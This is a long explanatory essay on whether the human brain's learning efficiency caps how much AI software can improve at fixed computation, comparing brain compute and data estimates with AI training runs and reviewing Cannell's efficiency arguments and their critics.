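# Does the human brain set a practical ceiling on what AI can learn from a given amount of computation?

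## What it would mean for the brain to be a ceiling

A human brain turns about thirty years of experience into the abilities of an adult expert. Suppose a computer performs as many operations per second as a brain and is given everything one person sees, hears, reads and tries by the age of thirty. If its software learned exactly as a brain does, the machine would end up about as capable as that person. Researchers disagree about whether better software, on the same machine and with the same experience, could make it far more capable, or whether the brain is already close to the best any program could do.

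In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that once AI matches top human researchers, a further millionfold gain from software would allow about a thousand times as many copies, each four times faster and much more capable than the best people. If the brain is a ceiling, software gains stop once AI learns as efficiently as people do, and any further gains have to come from more or better chips.

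### Budgets and efficiency

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into skill. It includes the architecture, meaning how a network's units connect, and the update rule, meaning how those connections change with experience. The algorithm is distinct from the skills it produces. For example, children in Lagos and Osaka learn to speak different languages using much the same algorithm.

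Any learner has a compute budget and a data budget. The compute budget is the total computation it can use for learning, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, puts the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. Over thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. People usually compare estimates this rough in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^28 is four orders of magnitude above 10^24, or 10,000 times as large. The data budget is the amount of experience the learner gets, such as the text in a language model's training set, or the sights, sounds and conversation that reach one person in thirty years.

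One algorithm has higher training efficiency than another if it reaches the same capability with less computation, say 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24. It has higher sample efficiency if it reaches the same capability with less data, say by mastering a game in 100 matches instead of 10,000. Improving one can worsen the other. For example, a program that replays every match a thousand times in memory may need few matches but a lot of computation.

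Researchers put algorithms on a single scale by asking how much more computation an old algorithm would need to match a new one. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the old algorithm needs three times as much, so the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of three. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by this gain, so 10^24 FLOP used with an algorithm whose gain is ten counts as 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

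The result depends on which old algorithm is picked as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that when gains grow with scale, progress can look unbounded against one reference algorithm and absent against another. If no amount of computation would bring the old algorithm up to the new level, the gain is infinite and the measure is no longer informative. For a claim that the brain is a ceiling, the natural reference is the brain's own learning algorithm.

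### Three kinds of ceiling

People who call the brain a ceiling may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be nearly worthless for another.

They may mean that the ceiling is physical, so no program could learn much more than the brain does from the same amount of computation. Some limit like this has to exist. As Forethought observes, no software will ever give a basic calculator the performance of a top human expert. But it is unclear whether the limit for a brain-sized budget lies near the brain's performance or far above it. Showing that it lies near the brain's would take an argument that covers every possible program, including those nobody has thought of.

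Facts about the brain's hardware don't provide that argument. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* distinguishes efficiency in energy, space, speed, circuits and data. It sets aside software efficiency, which Cannell defines as how well the learned algorithms suit important tasks. A brain could use as little energy per operation as physics allows and still waste most of those operations on a poor learning method.

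In a second sense, the brain could be a ceiling on algorithms like its own. The brain adjusts each synapse, the connection between two neurons, using only signals available nearby, and it can't use one set of connection strengths in several places at once. Artificial networks need to obey neither restriction. Evolution might therefore have found nearly the best learner possible under these restrictions, while learners without them could be much better. This kind of ceiling would limit AI only as long as developers kept to the same restrictions.

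The last is a practical ceiling, where better algorithms exist but researchers never find them, or find them too late to matter. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a kind of AI far more efficient than today's. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would have found it already by pointing out that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, and that some things are hard to find. A practical ceiling depends on who is searching and with what tools, so it can rise even if the set of possible algorithms stays the same.

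Forethought uses the term "effective limit" for the point where software can get no more capability out of given hardware. Progress may stall well short of that limit, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) names diminishing returns and regulation as possible causes.

### More from the same computation, or the same from less

The claim that software could be four orders of magnitude better than the brain's can be read in two ways. It could mean that a learner that uses the full 10^24 FLOP reaches a level that the brain's algorithm would need 10^28 FLOP to reach. It could also mean that a learner reaches ordinary adult competence with 10^20 FLOP, which at the brain's rate is 10^5 seconds of activity, a little over a day.

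The downward reading is much less plausible, and quickly becomes more so as the computation shrinks. Forethought puts the effective limit four to ten orders of magnitude above the brain, an estimate it says involves a fair amount of guesswork, and it applies that range only upwards. It expects much less room downwards because nobody could train a human-level general AI on the computation that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, uses for a single pass through its network. Ten orders of magnitude below the brain's budget is 10^14 FLOP, or a tenth of a second of brain activity, which is too little for any algorithm to learn what the brain learns with its full budget. An objection to the downward claim therefore does not refute the upward claim.

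Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, already lets AI developers reproduce existing abilities with much less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the older model BERT for about 3% of its training computation. But a developer whose biggest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP can't use distillation to get abilities beyond what that run produced at the same budget, because the technique needs a model that already has those abilities.

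For the question of whether AI could go well past people, the upward reading is the one that counts.

### What "better algorithms alone" leaves out

Forethought separates three sources of growth in effective compute: better software, better chip technology and more chips. Algorithmic improvement alone means that software improves while chip technology and the number of chips stay fixed.

The best-known physical limits on computing mostly concern hardware. Landauer's limit, for example, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, which allows at most about 3×10^20 erasures per joule. If one FLOP involves roughly ten erasures, a conventional chip could reach at most 3×10^19 FLOP per joule. Today's chips reach about 10^13, so their energy efficiency could improve by around 6.5 orders of magnitude (reversible computing, which avoids erasures, might go further). Landauer's limit therefore restricts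 how many operations a chip can perform per joule, but not how much an AI can learn from each operation.

Some engineering work is a borderline case. Programmers can rewrite code so that chips spend less time idle or use numbers with fewer digits, which can greatly reduce the cost of training. But the brain's computation is counted in operations, so keeping chips busier only lets a developer finish the same number of operations sooner. The savings from busier chips are also limited, because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.

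Data is harder to classify. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in data quality as software progress, along with algorithms and training techniques. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) keeps data separate, and one of its examples shows how much this choice matters. A small language model called nanochat matches GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a roughly 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests that the drop might break down as follows.

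| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimisation for particular chips and set-ups | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The split is a rough guess made to check a larger argument, but it works as an illustration. By this guess, seven years of work produced a fivefold gain if we count only the learning algorithm, or fortyfold if we also count data.

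The same choice leads to two different questions about the brain. The strict version gives the machine one person's actual experience and nothing else, so that only the learning algorithm can differ. The looser version fixes only the computation and lets the developer choose whatever data works best. The looser version leaves far more room for improvement, because the largest single item on Forethought's list of possible gains over the brain comes from training on much more data than a lifetime holds, which the strict version doesn't allow.

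Better data can also take extra computation to produce, which often goes uncounted. When a large model writes the training text for a small one, developers usually count only the small model's training, as Epoch AI notes, so the saving looks bigger than it is. People get the same kind of help. A textbook condenses years of work by other brains, and the student's 10^24 FLOP doesn't include that work.

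### The argument for going past the brain

The case that better algorithms alone could take AI well beyond human learning rests on four premises:

1. The brain shows that its budget, about 10^24 FLOP and one lifetime of experience, is enough for human-level learning.
2. Its algorithm could be much better at that same budget.
3. AI learning algorithms are similar enough to the brain's, or can become so, for the first two premises to carry over to AI.
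4. Research can find the improvements without more hardware.

Hardly anyone disputes that the human brain can learn what people learn, which is why Byrnes calls the human cortex an existence proof. The doubt about premise 1 is that the lifetime computation budget leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the structure of a newborn's brain. The genome is far too small to hold an adult's knowledge, but it may hold a very good starting point, and AI developers would have to find an equivalent.

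Premise 2 is narrower than the claim that machines could outdo people. Byrnes lists several ways to improve on the human brain: more neurons, higher speed, better motivation, more of whatever sets geniuses apart, and copies that share what they learn. Extra neurons and extra speed both use more computation per second, and each additional copy uses computation of its own. These improvements don't support premise 2, though they may be excellent reasons to expect superhuman AI. Better motivation does support it, since a mind that spent its time on ideas instead of gossip would learn more from the same computation. Whatever sets geniuses apart also supports it, to the extent that it isn't just bigger brains.

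Much of the disagreement about premise 3 is easy to miss because it concerns an assumption behind a sum. Forethought estimates that the first AI able to do all AI research will learn two to six orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. It adds the four to ten orders of magnitude that it sees between the brain and the effective limit, and concludes that software could improve by six to sixteen. The addition works only if AI software can reach the brain's efficiency and then continue to that limit. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes treats the brain's algorithm as fundamentally different in type from a deep neural network, and sees no reason why the two should improve with size and data at the same rates. If Byrnes is right and developers stick with deep networks, the brain's performance is poor evidence about where AI will stop improving. Deep networks would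 have their own limit, which could be above or below the human level.

Premise 4 divides even people who accept the other three. Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like form of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only zero to thirty more person-years of research. Greenblatt, in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, expects early versions to need perhaps a thousand times more computation than a brain. He expects closing that gap to take a good while, and a shortage of computing power is likely to slow the work. Epoch AI adds a reason to think frozen hardware would slow progress. Some of the largest algorithmic gains of the past decade seem to have increased with the size of training runs, so researchers who could never run anything bigger might have missed most of the benefit.

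## How much computation and data a brain uses to learn

Neurons do not perform floating-point operations, so expressing the brain's speed in FLOP/s requires converting biological activity into equivalent computer arithmetic. The usual figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes from Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how fast a computer would need to be to do any mental task a human brain can, given the right software.

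A rate of computation that is enough to match the brain may be far higher than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the estimate to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by counting those in the only existing bridge over the river. The count might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is therefore not evidence that the brain uses its operations efficiently.

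### From neurons to FLOP/s

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Each time a neuron fires, it sends a signal to its outgoing synapses, so multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. A simple model of how one signal affects the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. The resulting estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

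Each neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which over 10^11 neurons gives the same range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning might add to the total, but many of the changes it involves happen more slowly than firing, so they may need less computation. Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, to matter for behaviour without adding much computation.

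The range could be too low or too high. If every neuron took as much computation as one deep network uses to imitate a single neuron in fine detail, the whole brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and many do much the same thing, so a good model might not need every one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

The functional method estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from a part whose job a computer can already do. The image-recognition program EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle guess is that this job takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain, and that a program would need 100 times more computation to do it as well as people do. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15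 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and a different guess about the share of the cortex could easily change the answer tenfold.

Estimates based on the retina vary much more widely. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs 10^9 calculations per second. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^12 to 10^15. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computation, and scaling up from them gives 10^16 to 10^20.

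A third method starts from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and at that power Landauer's limit allows about 7×10^21 bit erasures per second. If each FLOP erased as many bits as it does in today's digital multipliers, a 20-watt computer could perform at most about 10^19 FLOP/s. This isn't a strict upper bound, because the brain need not use such operations, but most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought the true requirement was far lower.

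The last method compares communication within the brain to communication within computers. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many signals per second cross the brain's connections, then multiplied by 500 to 600 FLOP/s, the amount of computation supercomputers have for each unit of similar traffic. The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100 chip and found the chip's at least as good, which would suggest an estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s or less for the brain. Carlsmith did not check either calculation closely.

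| Method | Starting point | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals arriving at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, visual cortex | An image-recognition program | 10^13 to 3×10^17 |
| Functional, retina | Models of the retina | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Energy limit | 20 watts of power | At most 10^19 to 7×10^21 |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons | From 10^14 or less to 3×10^17 |

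Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. In 2020, ten V100 chips at about $10,000 each could together reach 10^15 FLOP/s, so a lack of computing speed probably wasn't what kept developers from matching the brain.

### From a rate to a lifetime

Ajeya Cotra, whose draft report on AI timelines drew on Carlsmith's work, multiplied this rate by thirty years to get the lifetime budget of 10^24 FLOP. A rate 100 times higher, at 10^17 FLOP per second, would raise the budget to 10^26 FLOP, and a rate 100 times lower would reduce it to 10^22.

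The other choices in the calculation matter much less. Stopping at age 15 halves the total, and leaving out sleep removes about a third, whereas the two ends of Carlsmith's mechanistic range differ by a factor of 10,000.

Cotra did not think 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train an AI that could transform the world. As Byrnes recounts in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Cotra multiplied the figure by about 1,000, partly because neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees and partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Even then, Cotra gave the lifetime method only 5% of the weight in the forecast. In 2019 a run of 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had already used 10^23. Cotra reasoned that if 10^24 FLOP were nearly enough, some rich company would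 probably have trained such an AI already.

Byrnes replies that companies can't run an algorithm nobody has discovered. Byrnes also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, since Carlsmith had already worked out how many computer operations it takes to do what a neuron does. This second objection is convincing if the machine runs the brain's algorithm, but not if it runs one that learns less from each operation.

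### Could a gaming card do it?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and also train it from scratch. He expects the training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released that year, took about 2.6×10^24 FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is 2.6×10^21 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 gaming card could perform in about a year at its top speed of 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s.

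One reason Byrnes gives in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) is that Carlsmith's count of signals is too generous. Byrnes lowers it to between 10^13 and 10^14 per second and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. Byrnes also argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information that can't be compressed further. That is 12.5 gigabytes, about half the memory of an RTX 4090 graphics card, which has 24 gigabytes.

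The argument also relies on programmers finding shortcuts. For example, thirty neurons wired in a loop can produce a steady rhythm. A program could simulate every neuron, or it could calculate the rhythm directly with a single sine function, using a tiny fraction of the computation. Byrnes expects that people will find similar shortcuts for the brain's learning algorithm once they understand it.

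A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that graphics cards reach such speeds only on dense matrix multiplication, where the chip loads a number once and uses it many times. The brain's signals are sparse, so most synapses are idle at any moment and the active ones are scattered. An RTX 4090 can read about 10^12 bytes per second from its memory. If one second of brain activity involved 10^14 signals, and each needed its own one-byte connection strength, the card would need 100 seconds to read them all.

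The objection is strong against a program that copies the brain synapse by synapse, but much weaker against one that uses shortcuts. Nobody knows whether the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has shortcuts as good as the sine function, because nobody knows how it learns. That makes Byrnes's figure much more speculative than Carlsmith's, which doesn't depend on understanding the algorithm. If Byrnes is right, though, the brain is a far better learner than the figure of 10^24 FLOP suggests, so even an AI that could never beat it would have a lot of room to improve.

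### How AI training runs compare

The largest AI training runs now use much more than 10^24 FLOP. The largest in Epoch AI's published figures is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26. Aatish Bhatia (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article in Italian translation. That is more than 50 million times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-1 in 2018. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic also used about 10^27 to train Claude Mythos.

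Some leading models use less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the training that follows the initial pass over text. The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer. A reply on the forum points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

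Leading training runs therefore use roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. We can't tell from this ratio alone how much less efficiently the models learn, because they are trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes and end up with different strengths and weaknesses from a person's.

Forethought avoids the problem by imagining an AI that can do all of AI research, took 10^28 FLOP to train, and performs as well as a human expert per unit of computation used while working. The last condition matters because developers can use less computation in training if the model uses more while working. A model trained with little computation might reach expert level only by running for a thousand times as long, which would make its training look more efficient than it was. The imagined AI needed 10^28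 FLOP to reach a level that a person reaches with 10^24, so its training efficiency is four orders of magnitude lower.

No AI developer is known to have used 10^28 FLOP in one training run, but Epoch AI reports that training computation grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate going from 10^27 to 10^28 would take around 17 months. The brain's computing speed is a bigger uncertainty.

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime computation (FLOP) | AI model with a roughly similar training run | Gap to an AI trained with 10^28 FLOP |
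|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | GPT-2, 2019 (5×10^21) | 6 orders of magnitude |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | GPT-3.5, 2022 (2.6×10^24) | 4 orders of magnitude |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | Grok-3, 2025 (over 10^26) | 2 orders of magnitude |

Forethought's range of two to six orders of magnitude allows for uncertainty about both the brain and the AI, but uncertainty about the brain alone is as wide as that range. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s and an AI matches experts after 10^26 FLOP of training, there is no gap. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s and the AI needs 10^30 FLOP, the gap is eight orders of magnitude. Two to six is a reasonable central guess, but the true figure could well fall outside it.

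### How much experience a person gets

The brain's data is even harder to quantify than its computation. Forethought counts one data point per second, or about 10^9 in thirty years. The brain has 10^14 synapses, which roughly correspond to a neural network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By this count, a person has 100,000 synapses for every data point, which Forethought takes as a sign that the brain would benefit from much more experience than one life provides.

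Warstadt and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, say that a child needs fewer than 100 million (10^8) words of language, and that large language models typically use 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. A commenter on *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* guesses that a person hears, reads and thinks at most a billion words in a lifetime.

A person learns from thousands of times fewer words than a language model, but may receive more data overall if raw vision is counted. Another commenter there estimates that the eyes send the brain about 10^16 bits by the age of thirty. That is about 10^7 bits per second, or five bits per second for each of the roughly one million fibres in each optic nerve, which is plausible. The same commenter estimates that Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, took in about 10^13 bits, a thousandth as much.

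These counts disagree because they use different units and because most of what reaches the eyes is repetition. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives about 600 million bits and learns almost nothing. The same child can learn a new word from a single sentence. Forethought's figure of one data point per second is a convention. People can recognise about ten images a second, so ten data points per second would be as easy to defend and would raise the lifetime total to 10^10.

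The best way to measure how much data a child learns from depends on the skill. For language, words are the better measure, since children who are born blind still learn to talk and reason without those 10^16 bits of visual input. By that measure, AI is at least a thousand times less sample-efficient than a child. For catching a ball or finding a way through a crowded room, the number of words hardly matters, and a child has had an enormous amount of practice.

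Earlier experience also makes adults look like faster learners than they are. One commenter notes that DeepMind's game-playing programs needed about 10^8 frames to match people at Atari games, roughly 1,000 times as much play as a person needs. But the programs started with no experience, while the people had already spent years looking at moving objects and working out what causes what. Ten years of childhood is about 3×10^8 seconds, so at one data point per second, a person's total is similar to the programs'.

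### Models that learn from a child's share of data

Researchers have tested how much a neural network can learn from the amount of data a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on a fixed amount of text, much of it speech to children, dialogue and simple writing. The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one 10 million. The organisers test whether the models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and handle tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

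ELC-BERT won the first round, in 2023. Given pairs of sentences that differed in one point of grammar, it preferred the correct one about 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Warstadt and colleagues report that the best entries did better overall than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried feeding their models simple text first and harder text later, as a parent might, but this mostly didn't help.

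The winner read its text hundreds of times, which no child does, but it still used little computation. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per word, a model with 100 million parameters that reads 100 million words 500 times uses about 3×10^19 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do that much computation in only about eight hours. The model learns only a small part of what a child knows. It can't hold a sensible conversation, and it has never seen or touched the things it reads about.

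More computation still helps when the data stays fixed. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong relationship between the computation that entrants used and their average scores. The best entry learned from text both by predicting the next word and by filling in missing words. In a track that added images, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the data so that nobody could win just by repeating it more often.

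*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on 61 hours of recordings from a camera on one child's head. The recordings were made between the ages of six months and 25 months and covered about 1% of the child's waking life in that period. The network learned to match video frames with the words that adults were saying at the time. When given a word and four pictures from the child's world, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67% on the same test.

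The network did much worse on new pictures of objects against plain backgrounds, scoring 35%. A two-year-old who knows the word "ball" usually recognises a new ball, so the network had learned something much narrower than the child had. It also had far less to learn from, with 1% of the video and no chance to pick objects up, throw them or ask for them.

Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child, without any words. The best network reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ordinary networks with no special built-in knowledge of objects can evidently achieve much of that performance by learning from child-like data. These experiments narrow but do not close the gap in sample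 efficiency for particular skills, and none has yet produced anything like a child's general understanding.

### Whether evolution did the training

The lifetime budget leaves out evolution, and evolution may be why a child needs so little data. Cotra's report also estimated that repeating evolution on a computer would take around 10^41 FLOP.

The size of the genome limits what evolution can have passed on. Forethought estimates that the genome could contribute at most about 10^9 bits to the brain's learning algorithm. (The full sequence, three billion letters at two bits each, holds about six times that, but much of it has no known function and most of the rest is about other parts of the body.) A trained language model can store far more. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) reports a measured capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Chinchilla, with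 70 billion parameters, can store about 2.5×10^11 bits, or 250 times Forethought's figure for the genome. Even the low estimate of what an adult brain has learned, Byrnes's 10^11 bits, is 100 times the most the genome could contribute.

Most of what an adult knows must therefore come from experience. Byrnes adds in *Foom & Doom 1* that the cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same layout, and argues that they start out more or less random. People also learn to do science and build rockets, which evolution can't have prepared them for directly.

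But a small amount of inherited information can be very valuable. A foal stands within hours of birth, so genes can specify some skills almost completely. A good learning rule, a useful pattern of early wiring and a set of built-in rewards, such as an interest in faces and voices, could all fit into far fewer than 10^9 bits. A short program can also be hard to find. The code for training a modern neural network can be short, but researchers needed decades of trial and error to develop it.

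This makes evolution more like AI research than like a training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* counts only the final training run as a model's training compute, leaving out earlier experiments. Those experiments are expensive too. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Comparing 10^24 FLOP for a person with 10^27 FLOP for a model leaves out both evolution and the research experiments, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

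The computation evolution used is therefore a reason to question premise 4, that researchers can find better algorithms without more hardware. It should not be added to the estimate for one lifetime's learning, because once developers found an equivalent of the newborn brain, they could copy it into every later model with almost no extra computation, just as each child gets a genome without repeating evolution. It is still unknown how much of the human advantage comes from this starting point and how much from the way the brain learns afterwards, because nobody has been able to copy a newborn's wiring into a machine or observe a child learning without it.

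## The case that the brain is already near the limit

Jacob Cannell, who founded the computing company Vast.ai, has made the fullest case for a ceiling. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be, given 10 watts of power and about 10 billion moments of experience.

The implications for AI depend on how far the brain is from the physical limits on energy efficiency. If it is six orders of magnitude short of them, engineers who match the brain will still have room for a millionfold improvement, and a self-improving AI might achieve it quickly. If the brain is already near those limits, engineers will have made most of the possible improvement by the time they match it.

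Cannell argues mainly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that an AI could improve itself from human level to far beyond it within days. Yudkowsky thinks the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, and that its software is less than 1% efficient.

### Energy, circuits and data

Cannell estimates that the brain's energy use is within roughly a factor of ten of the minimum it needs. He treats a wire, or the fibre that carries a neuron's signal, as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses up to one electronvolt (1.6×10^-19 joules) to pass a bit to the next. At an average of 10 bits per second, the brain's wiring would need about 1 watt. He also treats each signal arriving at a synapse as one multiplication of two 8-bit numbers. An analog device needs about 100,000 charged particles to do that accurately,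 which adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. The brain actually runs on about 10 watts.

His argument about circuits starts with how few steps the brain needs to recognise an object. People can do this in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about 10 milliseconds, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps. The brain's wiring also looks efficient. Much of the brain's work is multiplying a list of inputs by a grid of connection strengths, and the most compact analog circuit for this has one set of wires crossing another. The cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, has a three-dimensional version of that layout.

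Cannell's best evidence comes from vision. Artificial networks trained on natural images learn much the same features in their early layers as the first visual area of the cortex does. He argues that the cortex learns everything by one general method, so evidence that it is efficient at vision is evidence that it is efficient in general. That conclusion is much broader than the evidence, which covers only a small part of vision. Two systems can learn to detect edges in the same way and still differ greatly in how well they learn physics. A short sequence of steps can also waste a lot of work, because billions of neurons can be active at each step.

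On data, Cannell compares the brain with the AI systems of the time:

- **Images:** By 2021 a network could match a trained person after seeing about 100 labelled examples per category, though it went through them several times.
- **Go:** DeepMind's AlphaZero matched human champions after about 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years. But it examined at least ten times as many imagined positions per move as a person does.
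- **Language:** Cannell expected models to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance.

Cannell concludes that none of these comparisons shows that the brain learns inefficiently. But at most they show that the AI systems of 2022 didn't learn much more efficiently than the brain, which leaves open whether later systems will. Cannell also holds that brains and artificial networks follow the same broad scaling laws, but two learners could follow the same law even if one needed 10,000 times as much computation as the other to reach any given level of skill.

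If many different AI designs matched the brain's efficiency and then stopped improving, that would be evidence of a ceiling, at least for algorithms like the brain's. So far, the data comparisons mostly show AI catching up or still behind.

### How close the brain is to Landauer's limit

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3×10^-21 joules, or 0.02 electronvolts.

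In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell assumes that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts. Each operation therefore uses 10^-13 joules, or about 620,000 electronvolts, enough to erase some 30 million bits at Landauer's limit.

Cannell thinks most of that gap is unavoidable. At 0.02 electronvolts a switch gives the wrong answer about half the time, so a reliable one needs closer to 1 electronvolt. An accurate analog multiplication needs thousands of electronvolts, and the wiring needs even more. A millionfold improvement would leave about 0.6 electronvolts for a whole synaptic operation, which he considers too little for any conventional computer.

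DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, disputes each of these energy requirements in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A reliable switch may need more energy to hold a bit, but physics allows a machine to recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A digital device could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, so a computer need not use the analog method, which takes more energy. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

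The choice of minimum makes a huge difference:

| Energy per synaptic operation | Electronvolts | Power for 10^14 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| What the brain uses | 620,000 | 10 watts |
| Cannell's minimum for the multiplication | 6,000 | 0.1 watts |
| DaemonicSigil's minimum for the multiplication | 0.32 | 0.000005 watts |

By DaemonicSigil's figure, the brain uses about two million times the minimum, which is even further from the limit than Yudkowsky's estimate.

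Cannell replies that he was discussing only conventional computers, which erase bits constantly, and accepts that he should have said so each time. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, may never be practical. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that physicists in the field largely ignore reversible computing because they see it as a non-starter.

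However, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit itself, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Professor Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that using Landauer's limit as an upper bound on the brain's computation was like using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election.

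Cannell's narrower claim about conventional computers was also disputed. A commenter on Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's 2023 post, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, asked how a synapse could be near any limit when each signal involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell must then pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit. He argued that it also stores a connection strength, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts it afterwards, and that doing this precisely takes many particles.

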